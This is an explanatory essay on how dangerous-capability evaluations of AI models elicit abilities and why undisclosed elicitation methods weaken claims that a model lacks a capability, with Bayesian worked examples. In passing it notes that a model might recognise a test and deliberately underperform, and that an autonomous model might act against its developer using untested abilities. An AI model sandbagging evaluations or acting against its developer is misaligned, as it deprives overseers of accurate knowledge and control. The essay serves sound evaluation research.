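# Why withheld elicitation methods weaken claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

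## What elicitation is and which parts of it are kept secret

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Testers cannot carry out the harmful act itself, so they use substitute tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen, since testers cannot watch the amateur build a bioweapon with its help. Other substitutes are open-ended questions that experts mark, practical tasks that the model does on a computer by itself, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help.

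Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model to show the most it can do on a task, including writing prompts, providing tools, allowing repeated attempts, setting a computing budget and giving the model extra training. A model's score therefore depends on how hard and how well the testers tried, as well as on the model itself. Developers and outside testers often publish the score but withhold much of the elicitation method behind it.

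### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers test their own models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a document that names in advance the capabilities the company would find intolerable without safeguards and ties test results to decisions about development and release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members of the Forum, an industry body, test their models. For a model behind the state of the art, a developer can usually stop at a simple comparison. The model passes if it scores consistently lower on biology questions than an older one that the developer already judged safe enough to release. Stronger models go on to more intensive tests. A low score on a simple test can therefore end the testing, which is presumably why the Forum considers it good practice to confirm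 that a low score reflects limited ability and not, say, a refusal to answer.

Governments also test models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and left release decisions to developers. Private firms do similar work with developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test run with OpenAI in which Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

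Astra also shows how a test result becomes a decision. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that early tests had left it unable to rule that level out for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), further testing had established that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, added safeguards, and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, where the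 requirements are lighter.

### The parts of elicitation, on one harmless task

Suppose a tester builds fifty puzzles like this one. A village library keeps its list of overdue books in a locked spreadsheet. The librarian who locked it has retired, but a folder of her old notes contains enough hints for a patient person to work out the password. The model has to open the spreadsheet. The task is harmless, but it closely resembles a real hacking test, and the tester faces the same choices.

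The model may refuse the task. Developers train models to turn down requests that look harmful, such as getting past a password. If a tester uses the publicly sold version and counts every refusal as a failure, the result measures the refusal training rather than the skill. A careful tester obtains a copy without that training, switches off any filters around it, and checks the answers for half-refusals, in which the model stops after a token effort. This matters a lot for hacking tasks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts written to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's published exploit-writing scores for Astra come from a configuration with special access for defensive work, not the default one. Test reports should include such details, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government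 bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

The next part of elicitation is the prompt. "Open this file" is a poor one. A better prompt describes the folder, asks the model to list the people, dates and places in the notes before guessing, and tells it to check each guess. Good testers write many versions and keep the one that works best. But tuning a prompt on the same puzzles that produce the final score will inflate that score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb would split the fifty puzzles into roughly three to look at by hand, thirty-seven for tuning, and ten held back for the final run. A prompt that suits one model may also suit another badly, and the second model's low score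 would then be weak evidence of what it could do.

So far the model can only produce text. It can guess that the password is the name of the librarian's cat, but it can't test the guess. A command line lets it do that, and a programming tool lets it try every pet's name with every year since 1950. To use these tools properly, the model needs a scaffold, which is software around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. The scaffold passes each result back to the model, stores the list of failed passwords, and condenses the notes when they get too long for the model to read at once. A bad scaffold might cut off the end of a long note, where the hint was, and the tester would then record a failure that the model could not have avoided. In more elaborate setups, testers run several copies of a model together, with some proposing passwords and others criticising the proposals.

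The inference budget is the amount of computing, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or attempts a model may use on a task. With a cap of a few thousand tokens, the model has to stop after the first few notes. A more generous tester raises the cap until a larger budget no longer helps the model open more files, or until the run costs more than the imagined attacker could pay. Many models also have a setting for how much reasoning they write out before answering, and more reasoning generally improves results but costs more. Reporting that setting would take half a line, but most researchers leave it out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

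Models answer with some randomness, so the same set-up can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If a model opens a given file one time in ten, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure. Ten independent tries give a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of at least one success. Evaluators use a measure called pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Picking the best attempt is easy when the task is to open a spreadsheet, because the tester can see whether the file opened. Ten attempts at a laboratory procedure, however, produce ten plausible documents. An expert or another model has to choose among them, and a poor choice loses the benefit of the extra attempts. The right number of attempts depends on the threat. An intruder who can try passwords all night needs only one success in a thousand, whereas one who is locked out after a single mistake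 needs the first guess to work.

The last and most expensive method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Many testers skip it. A thorough tester would train the model on several hundred solved spreadsheets from other imaginary libraries, none of them in the test, and then run everything again. That requires the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or access to the developer's training service, so an outside tester may have no way to do it. But Shah and colleagues point out that anyone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released openly, can easily fine-tune the safeguards away. They conclude that tests meant to put an upper limit on risk should use models whose abilities aren't suppressed by safeguards.

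AISI described its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and carry over poorly from one model or task to another. It cites research that equates the gains from elicitation with those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. To make the work more consistent, AISI gives its researchers a checklist. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material from leaking into the tuning, and report failed experiments as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat them. Before they stop, they also fix glaring faults in the set-up and work through the prompting techniques that might help. The checklist doesn't cover the more intuitive parts of the job, which AISI has left to a working group as "evolving norms". AISI's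 examples of techniques range from prompts to teams of model copies but don't include fine-tuning, which one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists first.

AISI also varies its elicitation to imitate different threat actors, the people or groups whose skill, money and access an evaluation is supposed to represent. A lone amateur may be unable to build a scaffold or judge whether an answer is good, whereas a well-funded group can do both and pay for a large inference budget. Whether elicitation counts as strong therefore depends on which actor it is meant to imitate. Shah and colleagues include this in their definition, which says elicitation should find the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. The International Network asks only for a level "relevant to the evaluation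 objective", which gives the evaluator more discretion.

Two testers with the same model and the same ten held-back spreadsheets could get opposite results. The first might send a single bare prompt to the public version and open none, while the second carefully takes every step above and opens eight. The second tester has a positive result, meaning that the model showed the capability in the evaluation. The first has a null result, meaning that it did not, and the cause is under-elicitation, which is testing that leaves a model scoring below what it could do with better elicitation. The first tester's procedure had a low detection rate, which is the chance that a procedure would reveal the capability if the model had it. The tester could have discovered this with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a model already known to open such files and seeing whether it succeeded.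 Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim that comes without its elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### What a report can leave out

The public mostly learns of these results from a model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. The report may omit the test questions, which here are the fifty spreadsheets and their folders of notes. Developers have a good reason to withhold them, because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. But without the questions, readers cannot judge whether they were too hard or had much to do with the danger in question.

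A report may also omit the model's outputs, the record of what the model wrote and did. A correct answer about a pathogen can be dangerous in itself, though withholding outputs would be unnecessary for the library. Without the outputs, outsiders can't tell whether a failed attempt came close or whether the software crashed halfway through.

The elicitation method is separate from the test questions and answers, and it matters most for claims that a model lacks a capability. It consists of the prompts, tools, scaffold, inference budget, number of attempts, way of choosing among them, and any fine-tuning, along with how the testers dealt with refusals. Testers could keep every question and answer secret and still report that they used a model without refusal training, gave it a command line, two million tokens per file and ten attempts, and did no fine-tuning. They could also publish sample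 questions without disclosing any of those details. The categories overlap in a full transcript, which contains the prompt and every use of a tool along with the model's answers. In practice, reports tend to leave out details in more than one category. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3, and found neither an example question nor full details of the elicitation in any of them.

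A developer can disclose some of its method and withhold the rest. Stating the number of attempts reveals little, but sharing the exact prompts or the scaffold's code might help an attacker or a competitor. AISI has published its general checklist, but in its 2024 statement it kept the details of its methodology confidential to stop anyone from using them to manipulate the tests. A developer can also show the method to an outsider in confidence. The outsider can then publish an attestation, which is a statement that it has checked the withheld details.

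This matters most for inability claims, which are claims that a model lacks a stated capability or has too little of it to matter. Testing for dangerous capabilities commonly leads to such claims. Shah and colleagues write that they would typically use dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a model is too weak for serious misuse and so needs no mitigations. An inability claim rests on a search that found nothing, and readers can judge that search only if they know how the testers conducted it. When a developer withholds its elicitation method, its inability claims therefore deserve less belief than they would if it had disclosed the method, and less than its reports of success.

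## Why a success can stand without its method and a failure cannot

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task. If the model opens one of the librarian's spreadsheets, she can confirm it by reading the list of overdue books, whether the tester sent one prompt or ten thousand. A claim that the model can't do the task is true only if no method would have worked, or at least none within reach of the people the evaluation is about, and no single attempt can establish that.

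Nobody knows how to prove outright that a language model lacks an ability, so testers have to search for it, and the value of a search that finds nothing depends on where they looked. A tester who opened eight of the ten held-back spreadsheets could show the eight lists without any notes on the method, but a tester who opened none has only those notes as evidence.

### An attack that anyone can check

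Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a checkable success. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, found a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. In such a scheme, anyone can check a signature with the signer's public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key should be able to produce one. HAWK had not yet been deployed, but it was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review.

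To break HAWK, an attacker has to compute a working secret key from the public key. The secret key is a 2×2 matrix B, and the public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose of B. Any matrix B′ with B′\*B′ = Q signs messages as well as B does. The usual attack searches for short vectors in a 2n-dimensional lattice, or regular grid of points, where n is 256 in the smallest version of HAWK. The computation this takes grows exponentially with n. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of this lattice could cut the problem to half the size or less, but not whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos found a way to do so. The attack, explained by Straznickas and Weis (2026) in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, looks for the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), where τ flips the sign of ζ, the number from which the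 matrix entries are built. Although V depends on the secret B, it satisfies equations that an attacker can write down from Q alone. These equations define a new n-dimensional lattice in which V is one of the shortest vectors, and from V the attacker can compute a usable B′.

A reader can skip all of that and still check the result by multiplying B′\*B′ and comparing it with Q. Straznickas and Weis, who work at Anthropic, made two HAWK-256 key pairs with the designers' own software and recovered working secret keys from the public ones. Each run took a few hours on a single server. Every attempt succeeded, and the designers' software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. Anthropic released the code, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that it can also generate fresh keys for anyone who suspects the first two were special. Even if Anthropic had kept the attack secret, a sceptic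 could have tested the claim by making a new key pair, sending over the public key and asking for a signature on a message of her choice.

HAWK-256 is only a practice target that the designers offered to codebreakers. Anthropic estimates that the attack cuts the work of breaking it from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. For the two versions meant for real use, the estimates fall from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², so both are still impractical to break. But the designers had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack, and they had had access to it since June. On July 29, the day after publication, they confirmed that it roughly halves the size of the problem and withdrew HAWK from the competition, because larger keys would have made it uncompetitive.

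A month earlier, a group of human researchers had announced a more dramatic attack on HAWK, which they had not run. They argued that an attacker could recover keys in polynomial time, so that larger keys would give little protection, if four plausible assumptions held. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days building the algorithm with the help of two AI models. At a toy size of n = 8, 17 of 2,467 samples succeeded. At n = 16, none of 51 did, but this was weak evidence by itself because 51 samples would probably have produced no successes even at the n = 8 rate. The claim failed because Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and one of the researchers later acknowledged that colleagues had shown an assumption to be invalid. The announced success came with nothing an outsider could run, and the failed replication persuaded people because Saarinen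 could explain why it failed.

### What the reader still loses

A reader who sees only a success knows that the capability exists, but not how much time and money it takes to elicit. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model usage charges, which a reader could not have worked out from the code alone. Other finds cost less. According to an Anthropic announcement reposted by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Mythos Preview found a batch of flaws in the video software FFmpeg for roughly $10,000 over several hundred runs. Many criminal groups could presumably afford that.

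Reliability is harder to judge. The finished HAWK attack worked every time, but that doesn't show how often Mythos would find such an attack if it started on an unfamiliar scheme. Readers need to know about the failures too. In another set of tests, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and it took full control of the program in ten cases. Reported alone, those ten successes would suggest that the model can break any program it is given. Many of the entry points may have had no such flaw to find, so ten in 7,000 probably understates the model's ability. A benchmark that Anthropic built with academic partners gives a better idea of reliability in cryptography. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of its easier schemes, and between six and twelve of its full-strength ones.

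Without the method, the reader also can't tell who else could do the task. The person who ran the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was no expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. For anyone worried about misuse, this detail of the method may be the most important one in Anthropic's account. If a lattice specialist had steered every step, the same code would have supported a much smaller claim. Expertise often matters. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) draws on early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 to suggest that results may depend on how well people direct and check the models. Saarinen needed perhaps a few hundred prompts for his two days' work, and he complains that AI companies make research sound as if it takes a single prompt. A success with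 a hidden method therefore shows that somebody could do the task, but a safety decision may depend on whether an amateur could.

### Whether secrecy weakens successes too

HAWK is an unusually favourable example. Many dangerous-capability tests end in an exam score or an expert's mark, which readers can't confirm by testing whether the model's answer works. If the developer also hides how it got the score, readers have good reasons to doubt a reported success as well as a reported failure.

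The model may have seen the answers during training. This is unlikely for HAWK, since nobody had published the attack, and a government review in May 2026 had said that related techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to it. Answers to exam questions, however, may already have been published. A transcript might show the model jumping straight to an answer, but a model can also write out plausible working for an answer it has memorised. A second laboratory that repeats the test needs new questions, because the model may have memorised the answers to the original ones. Memorised knowledge can still be dangerous, since a model that recites a working recipe for a pathogen gives the user that recipe, but its score is weak evidence of how it would do on problems that nobody has written up.

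A human may have supplied the key step. A valid HAWK signature proves that somebody found an attack, but the public relies largely on Anthropic's word that a model did. Anthropic says in its announcement that Mythos worked "mostly autonomously". Straznickas and Weis are a little more guarded, calling most of the discoveries "AI-assisted" and describing their own part as mainly directing, organising and verifying. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) likewise credits the model with helping. According to Saarinen, the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients. The result is no less impressive for that, because the team hadn't combined them, but a well-informed human could have given the decisive hint in a sentence.

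A full transcript would do much to settle this, and Anthropic published part of one for a second result. Mythos had also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800, though the attack is still far from practical. Anthropic released the main prompts, typing errors included, and the model's reasoning from the session that produced the central idea. The prompts contain impatience and encouragement but no mathematics. But nobody can run the full attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The AES result therefore has better evidence of who found the attack than the HAWK result does, but weaker proof that the attack works. A transcript that the developer selects is also weaker evidence than a repeat, in which outsiders give the same model a new problem and watch what it does.

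Graders make mistakes too. The designers' software checks the result for HAWK, but an expert has to grade a laboratory protocol, and might pass a fluent answer that contains a fatal error. Publishing the answer would let a second expert grade it, so in this case the answer is more useful to the reader than the prompt that produced it.

Fine-tuning a model on several hundred solved examples may teach it a skill it didn't have. A product or a transcript can't rule this out, since both come from the model after fine-tuning. Outsiders would have to repeat the test on the model without fine-tuning. Whether it matters that the skill was taught depends on the attacker. Someone who has stolen the weights can do the same training, so a skill that is easy to teach is a real danger in that case. A customer of a closely monitored service may have no way to teach it.

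A company that sells AI models may gain by exaggerating what they can do. Sceptics accused Anthropic of this, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview across a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found "a step up over previous frontier models" in its own tests. Outside testing removes the worry about the developer's motives, at least for the abilities it covers. For software flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that will let readers confirm later that the company had already written down the details. Until it reveals those details, the hashes don't show that the flaws are real. A developer also has motives to understate what its models can do, since a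 null result can let it avoid safeguards and delay.

A bare announcement of success therefore deserves some doubt, but outsiders can often remove that doubt without learning the method, by checking what the model produced. They mostly can't do this with a failure. A failed test leaves no product to check, and its transcript shows only one approach that didn't work. If a second laboratory repeats the test with the same weak set-up, the model will probably fail again, and the matching results will look like confirmation that it lacks the capability.

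The AES project nearly ended in such a failure. The first runs found nothing, and the model wrote that "there's nothing easy to find" because AES is the most-studied cipher of its kind. That explanation was sensible, and a tester could have reported a null result. Instead, the researcher told the model that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try. The model then rewrote its own set-up to look for new ideas, and after a few more nudges and several days of work it had the improved attack. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with HAWK, where one copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible and a second copy made it work. A reader who knew that the first AES runs had failed, but not what the researcher had asked for, could not have known that a few blunt sentences were missing from the prompts.

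### The view that evaluations give only lower bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, treat this asymmetry as a basic limit on testing. They argue that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability, so evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. Developers therefore learn the minimum protection they need, but not how much more they might need.

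Their main reason is that there is no principled way to tell whether a test has got the best out of a model. Someone may always find a better scaffold or do another round of training. In one case they cite, a new scaffold raised a model's score on a set of hacking tasks from 5% to 71%. A model may also pick up the missing parts of a skill from material it reads during the task, so weak scores on those parts don't rule out the whole skill. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning can draw out a hidden skill when people have examples to train on, but nobody has examples of attacks that humans haven't invented.

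In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list what must be true for a null result to be reassuring. The testers must have thought of every relevant route to harm, used substitute tasks that any dangerous model could do, and elicited the model's capabilities adequately. They propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate.

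"Conclusively" is too strong, because a success can mislead in many ways. Even a sound success shows only that the model can do the tested task, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves say it's unclear how well such results carry over to the real world. A model that passes an exam on pathogens may be of little use to someone in a laboratory.

Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception to their rule about upper bounds when the risk is misuse. To judge that risk, testers need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, but they don't need to find everything it could ever do. Testers might have this advantage because they can fine-tune a copy without refusal training, while attackers get only a monitored service. If testers with that advantage fail, attackers probably will too, so the failed test can put a practical ceiling on misuse. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought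 that evaluations fell well short of this standard, and they warned that the advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. They see no such exception for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no tester had found.

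## How much a failed test should change a reader's belief

If good testers can put a practical upper limit on misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart allow, then a test that fails to find a dangerous ability is some evidence that the model lacks it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives how much a reader should change her belief. She starts with her estimate, before the test, of the chance that the model has the ability. She also needs the chance that the test procedure would report the ability in a model that has it (the detection rate, q₁) and in a model that lacks it (the false-alarm rate, q₀).

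### One failed test

If 300 of 1,000 models can open the librarian's spreadsheets, someone who knows nothing else about a model should give it a 30% chance of having the ability. A test of all 1,000 with a 90% detection rate and no false positives catches 270 of the capable models and misses 30. The 700 others also fail, so a model that fails has a 30 in 730 chance, or about 4%, of having the ability. With a 20% detection rate, the test misses 240 capable models, and the chance is 240 in 940, or about 26%, which is hardly lower than the original 30%.

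The general formula is easier to write in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Let C mean that the model has the ability and F that the test failed. Bayes' rule gives P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) / P(F), and the same expression with "not C" in place of C. Dividing one by the other removes P(F) and leaves

odds after the failure = odds before × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

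A 30% chance is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is zero, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.1, giving 0.043, which is again a 4% chance. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, depends only on the procedure, so two people who disagree about a model beforehand can still agree on how much a failure should change their odds. A reader who starts at 70%, perhaps because the model's predecessor nearly completed the task, ends at 19% after a failure with the strong procedure and at 65% after a failure with the weak one.

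When the developer withholds the method, the reader has to guess q₁. Suppose she thinks 90% and 20% are equally likely. Of the 300 capable models, 150 then face the strong procedure, which misses 15, and 150 face the weak one, which misses 120. That makes 135 capable models among 835 failures, or about 16%. If the developer later disclosed its method, her estimate would move to 4% for the strong procedure or 26% for the weak one. When a developer uses the strong procedure but withholds that fact, her estimate therefore falls from 30% to 16% instead of 4%, which loses nearly half of the reassurance the test could have given.

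A success multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀, and a low detection rate weakens this evidence much less than it weakens the evidence from a failure. Suppose the procedure reports a false success one time in a hundred, because of a lenient grader or a memorised answer. A success then raises the reader's belief from 30% to about 97% if the detection rate is 90%, and to about 90% if it is 20%. A false-success rate this small barely changes the effect of a failure, moving the weak procedure's multiplier from 0.80 to 0.81.

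### Negative swabs and a missing aircraft

Doctors use the same formula, but they call a test's detection rate its sensitivity and one minus its false-alarm rate its specificity. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) models COVID-19 testing and assumes a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97% for rapid antigen tests, and 90% and 98% for laboratory PCR tests. With these figures, if 20% of the people tested in a hospital have the virus, a patient has a 7% chance of being infected after a negative rapid test and a 2.5% chance after a negative PCR test.

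A patient who hears only that "the test was negative" can't tell which figure applies, and even knowing the name of the test isn't quite enough. Wikramaratna, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the false-negative test probability of SARS-CoV-2 by RT-PCR*, found that PCR was less likely to detect an infection from a throat swab than from a nasal swab, and less likely the more time had passed since symptoms began. The patient needs to know the swab site and timing, just as the reader of an AI evaluation needs to know the prompts and the scaffold.

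Medical laboratories can estimate a test's sensitivity from many infected patients, but nobody can do that for a search that happens once, and an AI evaluation is often closer to this case. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Two ships listened for the underwater beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing, and two later sonar searches also failed. The French accident investigators then asked a team of search analysts where the wreckage was likely to be, given all these failures. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The analysts drew 75,000 possible positions and multiplied the weight of each by the chance that the searches would have missed wreckage there, which is the 1 − q₁ of the formula above.

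That chance was hard to estimate. For the ships' sensors, the team assumed a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range, and an 80% chance that each beacon had survived the crash. If the two beacons survived or broke independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If they always survived or broke together, because they sat close to each other, the chance was 72%. The team settled on 77%, so every position the ships had covered kept 23% of its weight.

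That was too confident. The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and when investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it made no sound. Probably neither beacon had ever worked. The team had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck was in a high-probability part of that map. Searchers found it in April 2011 after a week. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have accounted for both working and failed beacons in one calculation. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that if the beacons had worked, the ships would very likely have heard them and nobody would have needed the analysts. The searches that analysts are asked to interpret are therefore disproportionately ones in which something went wrong.

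The team treated its other searches differently. Aircraft had searched for almost six days before finding any floating debris. A competent search seemed so unlikely to take that long that the team assigned a 70% chance that this one had been ineffective for unknown reasons. The sonar, by contrast, was evidently working, since it had picked up oil drums and other small objects on the ocean floor, which served as a positive control.

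### Five failures of the same method

Developers rarely run a test only once. Suppose the reader who ended at 16% learns that the tester had run the whole procedure five times and that it failed every time. The tester used the same method throughout, so the method was either strong in all five runs or weak in all five. Applying the multiplier of 0.45 five times, which brings her belief down to 0.8%, wrongly treats each run as if the tester had chosen a new method at random.

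Practically none of the 150 capable models tested with the strong procedure would fail all five runs. About a third of the 150 tested with the weak one would, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. So 49 of the 749 models that failed every run would be capable, or 6.6%, about eight times the naive estimate.

Even 6.6% may be too low, because that calculation treats each run as an independent 20% chance for the weak method to succeed, as if failure were just bad luck. If the scaffold cuts off the same note every time, and the note contained the hint, all five runs fail for the same reason and the last four add no evidence. The table shows the reader's belief under each assumption, starting from 30% and with no false alarms.

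| Assumed detection rate | After one failure | After five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on each run | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 20% on each run | 26% | 12% |
| 90% or 20%, with a newly chosen method for each run | 16% | 0.8% |
| 90% or 20%, with one method for all runs | 16% | 6.6% |
| 90% or 20%, and all runs succeed or fail together | 16% | 16% |

A different test helps only if it misses different cases. With the figures Pokharel and colleagues use, following every negative rapid test with a PCR raises the combined sensitivity to 97% if the two tests err independently. If they tend to miss the same patients, the PCR detects less than its usual 90% of the cases the rapid test missed.

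Even a small chance that repeated tests share a fault limits how much evidence repetition can add. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show this for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect about half the time. They also suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make his guilt 95% certain. Past a certain point, more agreement even makes guilt less likely, because witnesses are more likely to be unanimous in a biased line-up than in an unbiased one. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

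The same thing can happen to a well-designed AI test. Suppose each run detects the ability 90% of the time when the software works, but there is a 5% chance of a software fault that makes every run fail. One failure lowers the reader's belief that the model has the ability from 30% to about 6%. Three failures lower it to 2.1%, and three hundred also leave it at 2.1%, because by then the fault is the only plausible reason a capable model would have failed every run. In general, if there is a chance w that the set-up cannot bring out the ability, no number of repeats can push the multiplier below w.

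Some scores suggest that the test itself went wrong. A model that knows nothing and guesses on forty questions with four options each should get about ten right. Its chance of getting none right is about one in 100,000, so a score of zero is more likely to come from software misreading the answers than from the model's ignorance.

### Measuring the evidence in bits

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. A null result from n independent trials provides n × |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits of evidence. Most of the paper is about how often a model gives harmful answers, which depends on its refusal training as well as its abilities, but the same formula applies to a test of ability.

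In one of Kaur's examples, a skilled tester adapts each prompt to the model's last reply. Kaur supposes that this campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine (3.17 bits), and a reader who started at 30% goes to about 4.5%. Kaur compares this with a benchmark of 520 fixed prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and supposes that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If none of the 520 prompts gets a harmful answer, the result provides only 0.38 bits of evidence and takes the reader from 30% to about 25%. The benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as the one failed campaign.

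This comparison slightly understates how informative the benchmark is, because a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and one that does so once in 2,000 are hard to tell apart with almost any test. If the alternative were a model that never gives a harmful answer, the same clean run would provide 0.75 bits of evidence, which is still less than a quarter of what the campaign provides.

How much a failed test should change a reader's belief depends on what counts as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last answer, has run one trial. Counting each prompt as a trial would turn 3.17 bits of evidence into 317, which is practically proof. Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the calculation. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. But a new seed offers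 little reassurance to a reader who can't see the elicitation method, because it gives the model another chance to get lucky without fixing a bad scaffold.

Fixed prompts can also overlap, since benchmark authors often write many variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

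A high success rate on dangerous models doesn't by itself make a procedure informative. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five independent failures provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the campaign that separates the two groups well. If it succeeds against 90% of both groups, a failure provides no evidence.

### What a large number of failures can establish

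Surgeons can use the rule of three to interpret a record of zero complications. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is over 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in 1983 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations. An event with rate p fails to occur in n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. After 300 patients without a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100. Kaur puts the limit at one in 174 after 520 prompts without a harmful answer.

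The rule deals only with the number of cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) tells reviewers to ask, when a study reports zero harms, how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Trials that use checklists or active monitoring record substantially more side effects than trials that wait for patients to complain. A trial of 3,000 patients whose doctors never asked about headaches has not shown that the drug causes headaches in fewer than one patient in 1,000.

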